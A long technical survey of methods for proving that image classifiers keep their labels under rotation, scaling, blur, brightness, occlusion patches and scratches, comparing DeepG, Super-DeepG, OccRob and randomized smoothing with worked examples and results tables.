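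Composition matters only for some proofs. A verifier that starts from a known test picture and bounds its pixels over all angles never rotates it twice. The problem arises in smoothing, which adds random rotations to a picture that may already be rotated, and in any guarantee for a picture that arrives without its original. Published certified accuracy usually refers to known test pictures, so a high figure for rotation gives the operator of a working camera less assurance than the same figure for a norm ball.

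### A grid of tests leaves gaps

Mohapatra and colleagues imagine testing a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90°. If the label is correct at 30° and at the next angle, 30.00009°, it may still be wrong somewhere between them. That sounds far-fetched for such a fine grid, but realistic grids are much coarser. Sixty steps in each of four parameters, such as an angle, a scale and two shifts, already give

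60⁴ = 12,960,000 pictures.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* introduced VeriVis, a program that took 5.9 milliseconds per picture to run a large ImageNet classifier on a laptop. At that speed, checking the grid would take 21 hours for a single photograph. Halving every step size would multiply the number of pictures by 16 and increase the time to two weeks.

Failures occur between tests, as the truck in light haze showed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) reports another case, in a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Sampled tests at varying distances to an approaching aircraft gave the advice "weak left" over a long range, but an exact calculation found a band of "strong left" within it.

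A grid can still prove robustness if we know a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. Suppose the margin can change by at most 0.5 per degree and we test every whole degree. Every angle is within half a degree of a test, so its margin is at most 0.25 below the margin at that test. If every tested margin is above 0.25, the prediction stays the same across the whole range. The limit of 0.5 per degree is a Lipschitz constant, and finding the smallest valid one for a neural network is NP-hard.

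Ball certificates can fill the gaps too. One ball around the entire set is useless, but a chain of small balls can cover the set piece by piece. For example, brightening an ImageNet picture by up to 0.1 moves it along a straight path of length 38.8, if no values need clipping. A ball of radius 0.5 covers a stretch of length 1, so 39 balls in a row cover the whole path. In *TSS*, Li and colleagues use this idea for rotation and certify the balls with smoothing.

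GeoRobust, the program introduced in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), searches for the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling without using a uniform grid. It divides the range of these changes into boxes, tests the centre of each, and keeps cutting the most promising boxes into thirds. It found the worst combination for a ResNet-50 on an ImageNet picture in a few seconds on average. If the classifier's scores have a finite Lipschitz constant, the search will eventually approach the true worst case, but with n parameters and D cuts in each it may need up to 3^(nD) tests, or about 43 million for four parameters and four cuts.

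When GeoRobust stops earlier, it uses the steepest slope between the points it has tested to estimate how low the margin could fall. This estimate can be too optimistic because the true slope can be steeper than any it has measured. GeoRobust is then a very good search method, but it provides a sound certificate only if someone supplies a proven Lipschitz constant.

### Scratches make pixels jump

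A proof based on sampled tests can cover the cases between them only if pixel values change at a limited rate. Batten and colleagues, for example, fit bounds to pixel values at sampled angles, then shift the bounds far enough to cover any value between the samples. They calculate the size of the shift from a Lipschitz constant for the pixel values. Rotation with bilinear interpolation has such a constant because a pixel's value changes gradually from one neighbour's value to the next.

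When a scratch with hard edges moves across an image, the pixel values have no finite Lipschitz constant. If a white line moves across a black background, each pixel stays at 0 until the line reaches it and then jumps to 1. Testing one position on each side of the jump does not show where between them it occurs. A verifier can instead assume only that the pixel is between 0 and 1, but this gives a box in which each pixel varies independently. Suppose a vertical scratch may lie in any one of 100 neighbouring columns of a picture 224 pixels wide. The set of possible pictures contains 100 pictures, each with one white column, but the box around them also contains a picture in which all 100 columns are white, hiding almost half of the scene.

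The jump comes from the drawing program more than from scratches themselves. A real camera's pixel collects light over a small area, so when the edge of a scratch crosses it, its value changes in proportion to the area covered. If the program draws lines this way, each pixel's rate of change is limited and the usual methods can be used again.

Hard edges can even help, because a line that always fills whole pixels can lie in only so many places, and a program can test them all. The vertical scratch takes 100 tests. But testing every possibility is impractical for more complex scratches. The curved scratches of Giulivi and colleagues depend on three points. Even if each point must fall on a whole pixel of a 224 by 224 picture, there are 50,176³, or about 126 trillion, combinations, not counting colours. Testing them at 5.9 milliseconds each would take more than 20,000 years.

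### Snow and frost have no simple formula

The smoothing proofs discussed so far rely on knowing what happens when a transformation is applied twice, and the bounding proofs rely on an expression for each pixel. Neither is available for snow. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that earlier smoothing methods covered only simple transformations such as shifts and rotations, because these are easy to analyse mathematically, and that scalable certificates for most complex ones remained unexplored.

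A transformation without a short formula can still have an exact definition. ImageNet-C's snow program always produces the same picture from the same photograph, settings and random numbers, so one can treat the random numbers as parameters. But a layer with one random value per pixel of a 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 of them, a third as many as the 150,528 parameters of a norm ball, so this kind of snow has almost none of the advantages of a thin set. The program also applies a threshold to these values, which makes pixel values jump, as they do with a scratch.

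ImageNet-C's frost is comparatively easy to certify because, at a fixed severity, the program that adds it can cut only a limited number of pieces from its few frost images. An image of 500 by 500 pixels contains 277² = 76,729 pieces of 224 by 224, which a program could test in under eight minutes. Testing every piece from all the frost images would give a complete certificate for that benchmark's frost at that severity. It would guarantee very little about a frozen windscreen, where the crystals form a different pattern each time.

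VeriVis takes a similar approach to fog, which its paper describes as hard to reproduce with simple transformations. It lays a smoothed, ready-made fog mask over the picture and tests every amount of smoothing. This found hundreds of errors in total across an ImageNet classifier, a commercial image service and a steering network. If a picture passed, the guarantee would cover only that one mask. The missing formula is therefore a much greater obstacle to certifying robustness to real snow and frost than to a program that imitates them.

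### Where few parameters make the proof easier

One argument that a guarantee is easier to prove here is that brightness has one parameter, while a norm ball around an ImageNet picture has 150,528. With so few parameters, VeriVis can list every distinct picture that a transformation can produce. The list is finite because image files store whole numbers, which limits brightness changes to steps of 1/255, and because the program rounds each shift to whole pixels.

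Rotation is harder because an angle can have any value. VeriVis uses the simplest interpolation, in which each new pixel copies the nearest old one. As the angle grows, the point a pixel copies from moves along an arc, and the pixel changes only when that point crosses the midline between two rows or two columns. VeriVis calculates all the angles at which some pixel changes. The picture stays the same between neighbouring angles on this list, so one test per interval is enough for a proof. The table gives the largest number of tests for a 224 by 224 picture and the average time per picture with VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier.

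| Change | Range | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±100 steps of 1/255 | 200 | 5 seconds |
| Shift | ±10 pixels | 400 | 9 seconds |
| Contrast | 0.5 to 2 times | 32,512 | 4 minutes |
| Square patch, 41 by 41 pixels | Any position | 33,856 | 4 minutes |
| Rotation | ±2° | 95,496 | 12 minutes |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 times | 244,036 | 30 minutes |

A norm ball contains too many images to check one by one. Even if each colour value can move by only one step up or down, an ImageNet picture has 3^150,528 possible versions, a number with about 71,800 digits.

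Listing every picture also leaves none undecided, and it works without any knowledge of the network's insides. With MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 70.7%, only 32.8% of 100,000 test pictures kept their label under all three mirror reflections. Two of the three turn the scene upside down, so some of the failures are forgivable. With an incomplete verifier, such a low figure might reflect a weak proof, but here it can only reflect the classifier. (The 32.8% includes pictures whose label was wrong from the start, so certified accuracy is no higher than this.)

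Combining changes multiplies the number of tests the method needs, so brightness and rotation together would take about 19 million tests, or more than a day per picture. The method also depends on the crude interpolation. Fischer and colleagues note that it becomes infeasible with bilinear interpolation, because each pixel passes through many intermediate values between one neighbour's and the next, and every step at any pixel produces a new picture.

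For some transformations, a proof needs no list. Sotoudeh and Thakur showed how to calculate a network's output exactly at all the infinitely many points on a straight line of pictures. Their method suits networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Along the line, the input to each unit in the first layer changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. The method cuts the line at every crossing. Within each piece, the inputs to the second layer also change at a constant rate, so the method can cut each piece in the same way, and it continues layer by layer to the last. On each final piece, every label's score changes at a constant rate, so if the correct label has the highest score at both ends, it has the highest score everywhere between them.

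Haze at a single distance and changes of brightness without clipping are both straight lines of this kind. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the calculation often took seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units, because most units never switch along the line. An exact answer for these changes can take less computation than an approximate one for a norm ball.

Theory supports this only up to a point. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse a general method that divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves like a straight-line formula and checks each region. For d input values and ℓ layers of at most n units, the number of regions is at most about

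n^((ℓ−1)·d).

With three layers and 100 units per layer, that is 10,000 regions for one parameter, 10¹⁶ for four, and a number with more than 3,000 digits for the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about computation, no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The number of layers is also in the exponent, and the problem remains NP-hard for a single parameter if the network can be arbitrarily deep, so having few parameters guarantees an easy proof only for shallow networks. Norm balls are no easier in this respect. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification over a box is already intractable in the worst case with one hidden layer.

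### How much of the difficulty lies in the set and how much in the network

Every proof has to describe the set of pictures and then show that the network gives all of them the same label. Batten and colleagues partly separated these two tasks. They rotated handwritten digits by up to 10° and used the same network and verifier throughout, but enclosed the pixel values between either single straight lines or bent lines with two segments. The bent lines raised the share of certified digits from 20% to 48%. The sample was only 50 digits, but the whole gain came from describing the set more closely.

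When the range is small, the curve is almost straight, and the remaining work is much the same as for a norm ball. On CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues combined a rotation of up to 2° with a slight slant and split the range into four parts. DeepG had certified 54.2% of the pictures. A stronger verifier that also used the 0 to 1 limit on pixel values raised this to 65.0% with straight-line bounds, and bent lines added only one more point. The network classified 68.5% of the unaltered pictures correctly, so at most 2.5 points were left to gain.

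Brightness changes and single-distance haze can be described exactly, so the only difficulty is in analyzing the network, which is usually easier than for a norm ball because there is only one parameter. For rotation over a wide range, much of the difficulty is in describing the set of rotated images, and splitting the range can reduce it but takes more computation. When guarantees fail to carry over to combined changes, the limitation is in the proof method, mostly in smoothing. Scratches are hard because current bounds handle their description badly and they have too many possible shapes to list. Real snow and frost need a description before a stronger verifier can help, because nobody has managed to define the set of images they can produce.

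## Proving robustness by bounding every pixel

A deterministic proof that rotating or darkening a picture cannot change its label has two steps. First, a program computes how light or dark each pixel can become over the whole range of the transformation. A verifier then uses those limits to bound the network's score for each label. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, the picture is certified.

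### Semantify-NN and the transformation as extra layers

Mohapatra and colleagues called their verifier Semantify-NN. It rests on the fact that many colour changes can be written with the network's own building block, the ReLU. Clipping a value z to the range from 0 to 1, for example, is

min(max(z, 0), 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

If z is 1.3, this gives 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, and if z is −0.2, it gives 0 − 0 = 0. A change of brightness and contrast can therefore be written as one extra layer in front of the classifier, with the original pixel values stored in its weights. The longer network takes as input the two numbers that set the brightness and contrast, instead of a picture. A small range for these two numbers is a two-dimensional norm ball, so any verifier built for norm balls can check the longer network over that range.

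The extra layers certified ranges of hue, saturation and lightness 40 to 110 times larger than those certified with a ball around the picture, even without splitting. With splitting, the certified change in lightness averaged 0.332 for a network that reads German traffic signs. A grid search found the first errors at 0.365, which left only a small range undecided.

Rotation suits the method less well. The extra layers must compute a sine and a cosine, then distances and interpolation weights, and the verifier encloses each operation in its own pair of straight lines. Each pair leaves some slack, which carries over into the next operation. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that digits and CIFAR-10 pictures would need about 40,000 parts. They reduced the work by letting neighbouring parts share one run. On traffic signs, this approach certified rotations of up to 31.5° on average, while the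 first errors appeared at 33.4°. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10.

### DeepG and one pixel of a rotating digit

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided the accumulated slack by treating the whole chain of operations, from angle to final pixel value, as a single curve. Their verifier, DeepG, bounds that curve directly. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of pictures, while a version that bounds each operation separately certified 14%. For 4% scaling, the figures were 75% and 23%.

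Their worked example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the digit turns by up to 45°. They sample five values of the angle φ, measured in radians (one radian is about 57°), and look for a line w·φ + b that lies on or below all five pixel values and is as close to them as possible on average. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software solves exactly, and the solution here is 1.07 − 0.9φ.

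| Angle φ | Pixel value | Fitted line | Line after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The fitted line is a lower bound at the five samples but not at φ = 0, where it gives 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value.

DeepG next has to find out how far the line rises above the curve at its worst. It cannot test every angle, so it uses a Lipschitz constant L, a proven limit on how fast the difference between line and curve can change. Over a stretch of angles with centre c and width h,

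excess anywhere in the stretch ≤ excess at c + L·h/2.

DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the highest upper bound on the excess until that bound is within a chosen tolerance of the largest excess it has found. In the example, the search returns 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.

The last step lowers the line by the sum of the two, 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is below the pixel's value at every angle in the range. The same procedure, raising a line instead of lowering it, gives an upper line. Together the two lines follow the pixel as it darkens, whereas a box would have to allow every value between about 0.3 and 1 at every angle.

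More samples bring the lines closer to the best possible ones, but the gains shrink quickly. For rotations of up to 2° combined with 5% scaling, the calculation took 1.2 seconds with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, and 96.5% of pictures were certified. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, it took 46 seconds, and 98.2% were certified.

### From pixels to scores

Because each pixel's limits depend on the angle, a verifier can use the fact that pixels change together. Let t run from 0 to 1 across the range of angles. Suppose one pixel lies between 0.8 − 0.5t and 0.9 − 0.5t, and another between 0.6 − 0.5t and 0.7 − 0.5t. A unit in the first layer subtracts the second from the first. Its lowest possible value is

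(0.8 − 0.5t) − (0.7 − 0.5t) = 0.1,

and its highest is 0.3. The input is always positive, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged and the verifier loses nothing.

Boxes only limit the difference to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the verifier cannot determine whether the ReLU is on or off. It has to enclose the bend with straight lines, and the usual upper line joins the two ends, which allows an output of 0.27 where the true output is 0. These errors add up over the layers until the lower bound on the correct label's score falls below the upper bound on another label's score, and the proof fails.

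Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces tightens the bounds on both the pixels and the network's output. Over a short range, a pixel's curve is nearly straight, and fewer ReLUs could be either on or off. Where the curve is smooth, halving the range cuts the gap between the two lines to roughly a quarter but only halves the height of a box. At a kink, where the point that a pixel copies from crosses into a new square of the grid, the gap between the lines also only halves. For digits turned by up to 30° either way, DeepG certified 86% of pictures using 6° pieces and 98% using 1° pieces, which was every picture that the network labelled correctly.

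The verifier must run once per piece. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* reduces this work by proving a whole region safe at an intermediate layer and checking whether later pieces fall inside that region. On digits, this made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times faster.

### What DeepG certified, and on which networks

Balunović and colleagues report the percentage of pictures they could certify among those the network labels correctly when unchanged. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, their method certified 87.8% of these pictures, which corresponds to a certified accuracy of 65% on their 100 test pictures. Boxes certified 28.4% of the correctly labelled pictures.

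The training method mattered as much as the bounds. The table shows four versions of one digit classifier under shifts of up to two pixels in each direction.

| Training | Random search found an error | DeepG certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 12% |
| With randomly shifted pictures | 4% | 46.5% |
| Against the worst small pixel changes | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Both together | 1% | 77% |

Training on shifted pictures removed most of the errors the search could find but left about half the pictures undecided. Adding small pixel changes to the training removed only three more percentage points of errors but raised the certified share by 30 points. The gap between the upper and lower lines affects the network like pixel noise, so a network whose output changes little under such noise is much easier to verify. A low certified share may therefore mean only that the network wasn't trained to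 be easy to verify.

DeepG also worked with larger networks at small angles. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 units, it certified 91.1% of the correctly labelled pictures for rotations of up to 2°, compared with 1.3% using boxes. Each picture took almost nine minutes. Computing the lines took about 25 seconds of that, so the verifier took most of the time on a network of this size.

### Bent lines

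A single line fits a curve with a sharp peak badly. Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side and take the highest of the lower ones and the lowest of the upper ones:

max(w₁·φ + b₁, w₂·φ + b₂) ≤ pixel value ≤ min(u₁·φ + c₁, u₂·φ + c₂).

They find and shift these lines much as DeepG does. Unlike splitting the range, this method needs only one run of the verifier. With no splitting, bent lines raised the share of shifted digits certified on a small convolutional network from 0% to 32%. On a six-layer network, the verifier could prove almost nothing with either kind of line, but the tighter bounds from bent lines helped it find real errors for 74% of the shifted digits instead of 26%.

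The verifier requires the region between the lower and upper limits to be convex, so the lower limit can bend only upward and the upper limit only downward. Extra segments therefore do little to tighten the limits on a pixel that brightens and darkens several times as the picture is enlarged. Under scaling, the advantage over straight lines was largest at a magnification of 1.25 and shrank beyond that. The method also needs a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, an exact search over the on and off states of the network's units, which becomes slow on large networks.

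On CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues reached 66% and DeepG 54.2%, but the two figures may not be directly comparable. DeepG's figure is again a share of correctly labelled pictures, and amounts to 39 in 100 of all pictures tested. Batten and colleagues use the same measure for their digit results. If they also use it for CIFAR-10, their result could have exceeded the network's accuracy of 68.5%, and more than 2.5 points were left to gain.

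### Fast boxes, with a network trained to suit them

In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) returned to boxes and made them very fast to compute. When a picture is rotated by an angle within a given range, the possible interpolation weights depend on the range and the picture's size, but not on its content. Their program therefore computes the limits of these weights once and reuses them for every picture. More than 99% of the weights are zero, so the program stores only the rest, and a graphics processor can handle all pixels at once.

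The speed lets them put verification inside the training loop. For each training picture x with label y, the program draws a random parameter a, such as an angle, and minimises

κ·ℓ(f(g(x, a)), y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(f̂(x, a − ν, a + ν), y).

Here g(x, a) is the transformed picture, ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer, and κ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term uses the worst-case scores f̂, which are the lower limit for the correct label and the upper limits for all others over a short range of width 2ν. So training rewards the network for being provably right over short ranges everywhere, and verification later joins those ranges together.

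The table compares this with DeepG on networks trained with the method that had worked best for DeepG. Each figure is a share of all the pictures tested, which numbered 100 for DeepG's certified figures and 10,000 for the others.

| Pictures and change | DeepG: clear pictures | DeepG: certified | Matched training: clear pictures | Matched training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 86% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
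| Digits, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.3% | 34% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2% | 65% | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 68.5% | 39% | 70.1% | 51.0% |

The cruder bounds certified nearly all of the digit pictures against the combined change, while DeepG certified a third of them. For CIFAR-10 rotation, both methods certified 65% of the 100 pictures they were both tested on. The cruder bounds took less than half a millisecond per digit, while DeepG took 19 seconds.

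Such boxes work only on networks trained for them. On a CIFAR-10 network without that training, the fast verifier could not get above 23% for rotations of up to 10°, even when the range was split into pieces of two millionths of a degree and each picture took more than seven minutes. Certifying an existing classifier without retraining it requires tighter bounds.

### Super-DeepG and the landing aircraft

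Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA published such a verifier, Super-DeepG, in April 2026. It keeps DeepG's three steps but removes the two parts that run poorly on a graphics processor.

Instead of solving the linear program, Super-DeepG uses the fact that the best line always touches at least one sample. In the digit example, a lower line through the sample at φ = 0.1 must not rise above any of the four later samples. The slopes from the first sample to those four are −0.10, −0.20, −0.475 and −0.90, so the line's slope can be at most −0.90. This gives 1.07 − 0.9φ, the same line as before. Super-DeepG does this for every sample and every pixel at once, discards no line that could be optimal, and keeps the best one. Ten samples were enough.

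DeepG's search for the worst excess goes one stretch at a time, since each division depends on the last. Super-DeepG divides the range into N equal stretches from the start and checks them all together. For a range of width W and a tolerance ε, it needs

N ≥ L·W / (2ε).

For the digits in pieces of 1°, about 250 stretches were enough. The results on 100 pictures per row were as follows.

| Pictures and change | Correct on clear pictures | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | Time, DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG |
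|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 s | 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278 s | 0.71 s |

With ten samples, the CIFAR-10 rotations took 1.90 seconds. The 315-fold speed-up in the table is partly due to hardware, because DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU. Yang and colleagues had timed DeepG at 78 seconds per image for the same range of CIFAR-10 rotations, which would reduce the speed-up in the table to about tenfold. Cohen and colleagues attribute their slow DeepG times to a weaker processor and the software container they used.

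The new speed matters most on TinyImageNet, a benchmark with 200 categories and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, which DeepG and the bent lines could not handle. Super-DeepG certified rotations of up to 5° for 18% of the pictures, in 3.73 seconds each, on a network that labelled 59% of clear pictures correctly and had not been trained for rotation. The fast boxes reached 10% on that network before the processor ran out of memory. The best network that Yang and colleagues had trained for boxes reached 17.4%, but it labelled only 32.2% of clear pictures correctly. Super-DeepG therefore certified about as many pictures without giving up almost half of the network's accuracy. About two thirds of the pictures that the network labels correctly still have no certificate for rotations of up to 5°, and nobody knows how many of those it would actually mislabel when they are rotated.

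Cohen and colleagues want to verify a network that finds the runway in a camera picture while an aircraft lands. The runway tilts in the picture when the aircraft banks and grows as the aircraft approaches. They rule out guarantees based on random sampling for this purpose because they want a guarantee that is deterministic and sound.

So far they have certified only classifiers. A runway detector returns coordinates, so a proof has to show that these stay close to the true values, which is stricter than showing that a label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues proved a similar bound for a network that steers a car. With their training method, they could prove that a tilt of up to 2° kept the steering angle within a range that averaged 5.4° wide, compared with 180° after ordinary training, which is too wide to guarantee anything.

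*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses another gap, changes in perspective. A runway is flat, so when the camera moves, the runway's image changes by a mapping called a homography. Homographies include rotation, scaling and shearing, but they can also make parallel edges converge.

### Blur

Blur is simpler to bound than rotation, because each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones in fixed places. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* covers blur with equal weights, where each new pixel is the average of a square of old ones. Only the size of the square can vary, from 2 by 2 pixels up to the whole picture, so 223 tests are enough to check every such blur of a 224 by 224 picture. The same number is enough for filters that take the median, lowest or highest value in the square.

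Real blur has unequal weights that can vary continuously. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents an exact verifier and notes that it could handle such filters if the altered pictures form a union of polytopes, meaning regions with flat sides. They do if the weights themselves are the parameters. The original pixels are known numbers, so the new value

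w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

is a straight-line function of the nine weights of a 3 by 3 filter. A proof for all non-negative weights that add up to 1 would cover slight defocus and short motion streaks in every direction. It would also cover a shift of the whole picture by one pixel, since all the weight can sit on one neighbour.

But the number of weights grows quickly. A Gaussian blur with a radius of three pixels needs a filter about 19 pixels wide, with 361 weights, and most settings of those weights don't resemble any blur a lens would produce. Treating the blur radius as the only parameter, and fitting lines to each pixel as DeepG does for angles, would keep the set thin. Yang and colleagues mention Gaussian blur as a possible use of their training method but did not test it.

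### Rectangles that hide part of the picture

Dirt, tape and scratches hide pixels instead of moving them. Mohapatra and colleagues could test every position of a square patch because they allowed only whole-pixel positions. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, let a rectangle lie anywhere, including between pixels. A pixel with value x under a patch of colour z becomes

x′ = x − s·(x − z),

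where s is the share of the pixel that the patch covers. In a picture of two by two pixels with 0.6 at the top right and 0.72 below it, a black patch of one pixel over the top right turns 0.6 into 0. If the patch slides down by half a pixel, the two values become 0.3 and 0.36. Pixel values therefore change gradually and don't jump, which removes one of the obstacles to bounding a scratch.

OccRob writes this rule as four extra layers in front of the network, as Semantify-NN does for colour. It then passes the combined network to Marabou, a solver that either finds a patch that causes an error or proves that none exists. To save time, OccRob splits the possible positions into smaller areas and tries the most likely wrong labels first. Guo and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for a patch of a single colour.

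The patch can also be uneven, with each pixel under it changing independently by up to a fixed amount. The table shows how many pictures were safe from every such patch, for a digit network with 600 ReLUs and a traffic-sign network with 343.

| Patch size | Largest change per pixel | Digits safe, of 30 | Signs safe, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.05 | 28 | 13 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.40 | 24 | 7 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.05 | 25 | 12 |
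| 5 × 5 | 0.40 | 8 | 2 |

Changing four pixels by a twentieth of the full range, too little for most people to notice, was enough to cause eight of the 21 signs to be misclassified. In the hardest digit setting, 7% of the solver's queries timed out, so the count of eight safe digits is less certain than the other results. Proving a digit safe took two to six minutes on average. The largest network in the study had 1,300 ReLUs, far fewer than the networks DeepG could handle.

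### How much of a scratch these proofs cover

OccRob directly covers a straight scratch that runs exactly along a row or column, because such a scratch is a rectangle one pixel wide. A certificate for a larger solid patch does not cover such a scratch, even if it would fit inside the patch, because the patch replaces everything under it with one colour while the scratch leaves most of that area visible.

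A mottled patch can reproduce any scratch that fits inside it, whatever its shape, as long as the scratch changes no pixel by more than the limit. The 5 by 5 patch with a limit of 0.40 covers faint marks up to five pixels long, but not a white line on dark paint, which would be covered if the limit were raised to 1. But a diagonal scratch 50 pixels high and wide would need a patch with 2,500 free pixel values, and such a patch could hide the whole sign or replace it with a different one. The curved scratches of Giulivi and colleagues, which have three free points, fit neither description.

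One family of certified defences against patches changes the classifier instead of the proof. The classifier looks at the picture through narrow vertical bands and takes a vote. Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide and each band covers 19 columns, with one band starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. This gives 224 votes. Damage that spans m neighbouring columns touches m + 18 bands. At worst, each of those votes moves from the winning label to the runner-up, so the label cannot change if the winner leads by more than

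2·(m + 18)

votes. A vertical scratch one pixel wide touches 19 bands, and a lead of 39 votes is enough. Nothing in the argument depends on the colour of the scratch or on whether it shines in the sun, and no verifier has to look inside the network.

A scratch that slants across 150 columns touches 168 bands, so a guarantee would require a lead of more than 336 votes, but there are only 224. Horizontal bands work for horizontal scratches in the same way that vertical bands work for vertical ones, but neither works for a long diagonal scratch. The method also makes the classifier less accurate on undamaged pictures, since each vote uses less than a tenth of the picture.

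## Guarantees from random sampling

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are far too large for a verifier, because the proof does not depend on what happens inside them. Like the defence with vertical bands, it takes a vote. A program makes many randomly altered copies of a picture, an ordinary network (the base classifier) labels each copy, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. The network and the vote together are called the smoothed classifier. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the picture cannot overturn the vote, and a formula gives the size of change the vote can withstand.

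### How a majority becomes a guarantee

The original method adds noise to pixels. For every value in the picture, the program draws a separate random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which sets the width of the curve. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and pB the largest share that any other label receives. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote stays the same for every change to the picture with an L2 length below

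r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ gives the z for a given share. Since 99% of the curve lies below 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

Fischer and colleagues extended the theorem from pixels to the parameters of a transformation. To certify brightness, the program draws one random number z for each copy and adds it to every pixel of that copy. The formula stays the same, but r is now a change in brightness. With σ = 0.3, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

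r = 0.15 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.70,

so no brightening or darkening of less than 0.70 can change the vote.

The case with only one parameter shows why. If the picture arrives brighter by b, a copy with random shift z has a total shift of b + z, so the bell curve of total shifts moves to the right by b. Before the move, the base classifier is wrong on 1% of the curve. We don't know where that 1% lies, so the proof assumes the worst case, which is everything above 0.70. As b grows, more copies fall in that region. At b = 0.70, half of them do and the vote is tied. For any smaller b, the correct label keeps its majority.

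The same calculation shows why pixel noise can't give useful guarantees for lighting changes. A program can only estimate pA from a sample of copies, so it uses a cautious lower limit. In *TSS*, Li and colleagues draw 100,000 copies for transformations such as brightness and allow a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is 0.99993, which makes r about 3.8σ. An ImageNet picture brightened by 0.1 is an L2 distance of 38.8 from the original, so pixel noise would need a width of about 10, ten times the difference between black and white. Noise on the brightness itself needs a width of less than 0.03 to cover the same change.

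### Transformations that combine into one

The proof for brightness works because a shift of b followed by a shift of z is a single shift of b + z. Li and colleagues generalise this property. If φ(x, α) is the picture x after a change with parameter α, the transformation is resolvable if every α has a function γ_α for which

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)).

Two changes in a row therefore always equal one change with some other parameter. The function γ_α must also be smooth and reversible, so that random values of β give a known distribution for the total change. If γ_α(β) = α + β, the transformation is additive and the formula for r applies directly.

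Some transformations become additive when their parameter is rescaled. Applying two gamma corrections in a row multiplies their γ values, so the logarithms add. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added to ln γ and one class gets 99% of the votes, the guarantee would cover every γ from 0.5 to 2, apart from the effect of rounding in image files. Applying two Gaussian blurs in a row adds the squares of their widths.

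A program can add blur but cannot draw a negative amount of it, so Li and colleagues replace the bell curve with an exponential distribution, which has only positive values. If its mean is m, the vote withstands every squared width below

−m · ln(1 − pA + pB).

They aimed to certify blur widths of up to six pixels, or squared widths of up to 36. If all the losing votes go to a single label, the winning label needs 99.96% of the votes at m = 5 but only 98.6% at m = 10. None of their 500 ImageNet pictures had a certificate at m = 5, while 51.6% did at m = 10. Raising m to 20 lowered the share to 48.4%, because the base classifier then had to label much blurrier copies. Accuracy on clear pictures fell from 63.4% at m = 5 to 59.2% at m = 10 and 53.2% at m = 20.

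Brightness and contrast together are resolvable but not additive. A change of contrast by a factor e^k also rescales the random brightness that the program adds afterwards, so noise of width τ acts like noise of width e^(−k)·τ. Li and colleagues first calculate how far this could shift the votes, which gives more cautious shares qA and qB. The picture then has a certificate for k and b if

√( (k/σ)² + (b / (e^(−k)·τ))² ) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(qA) − Φ⁻¹(qB)).

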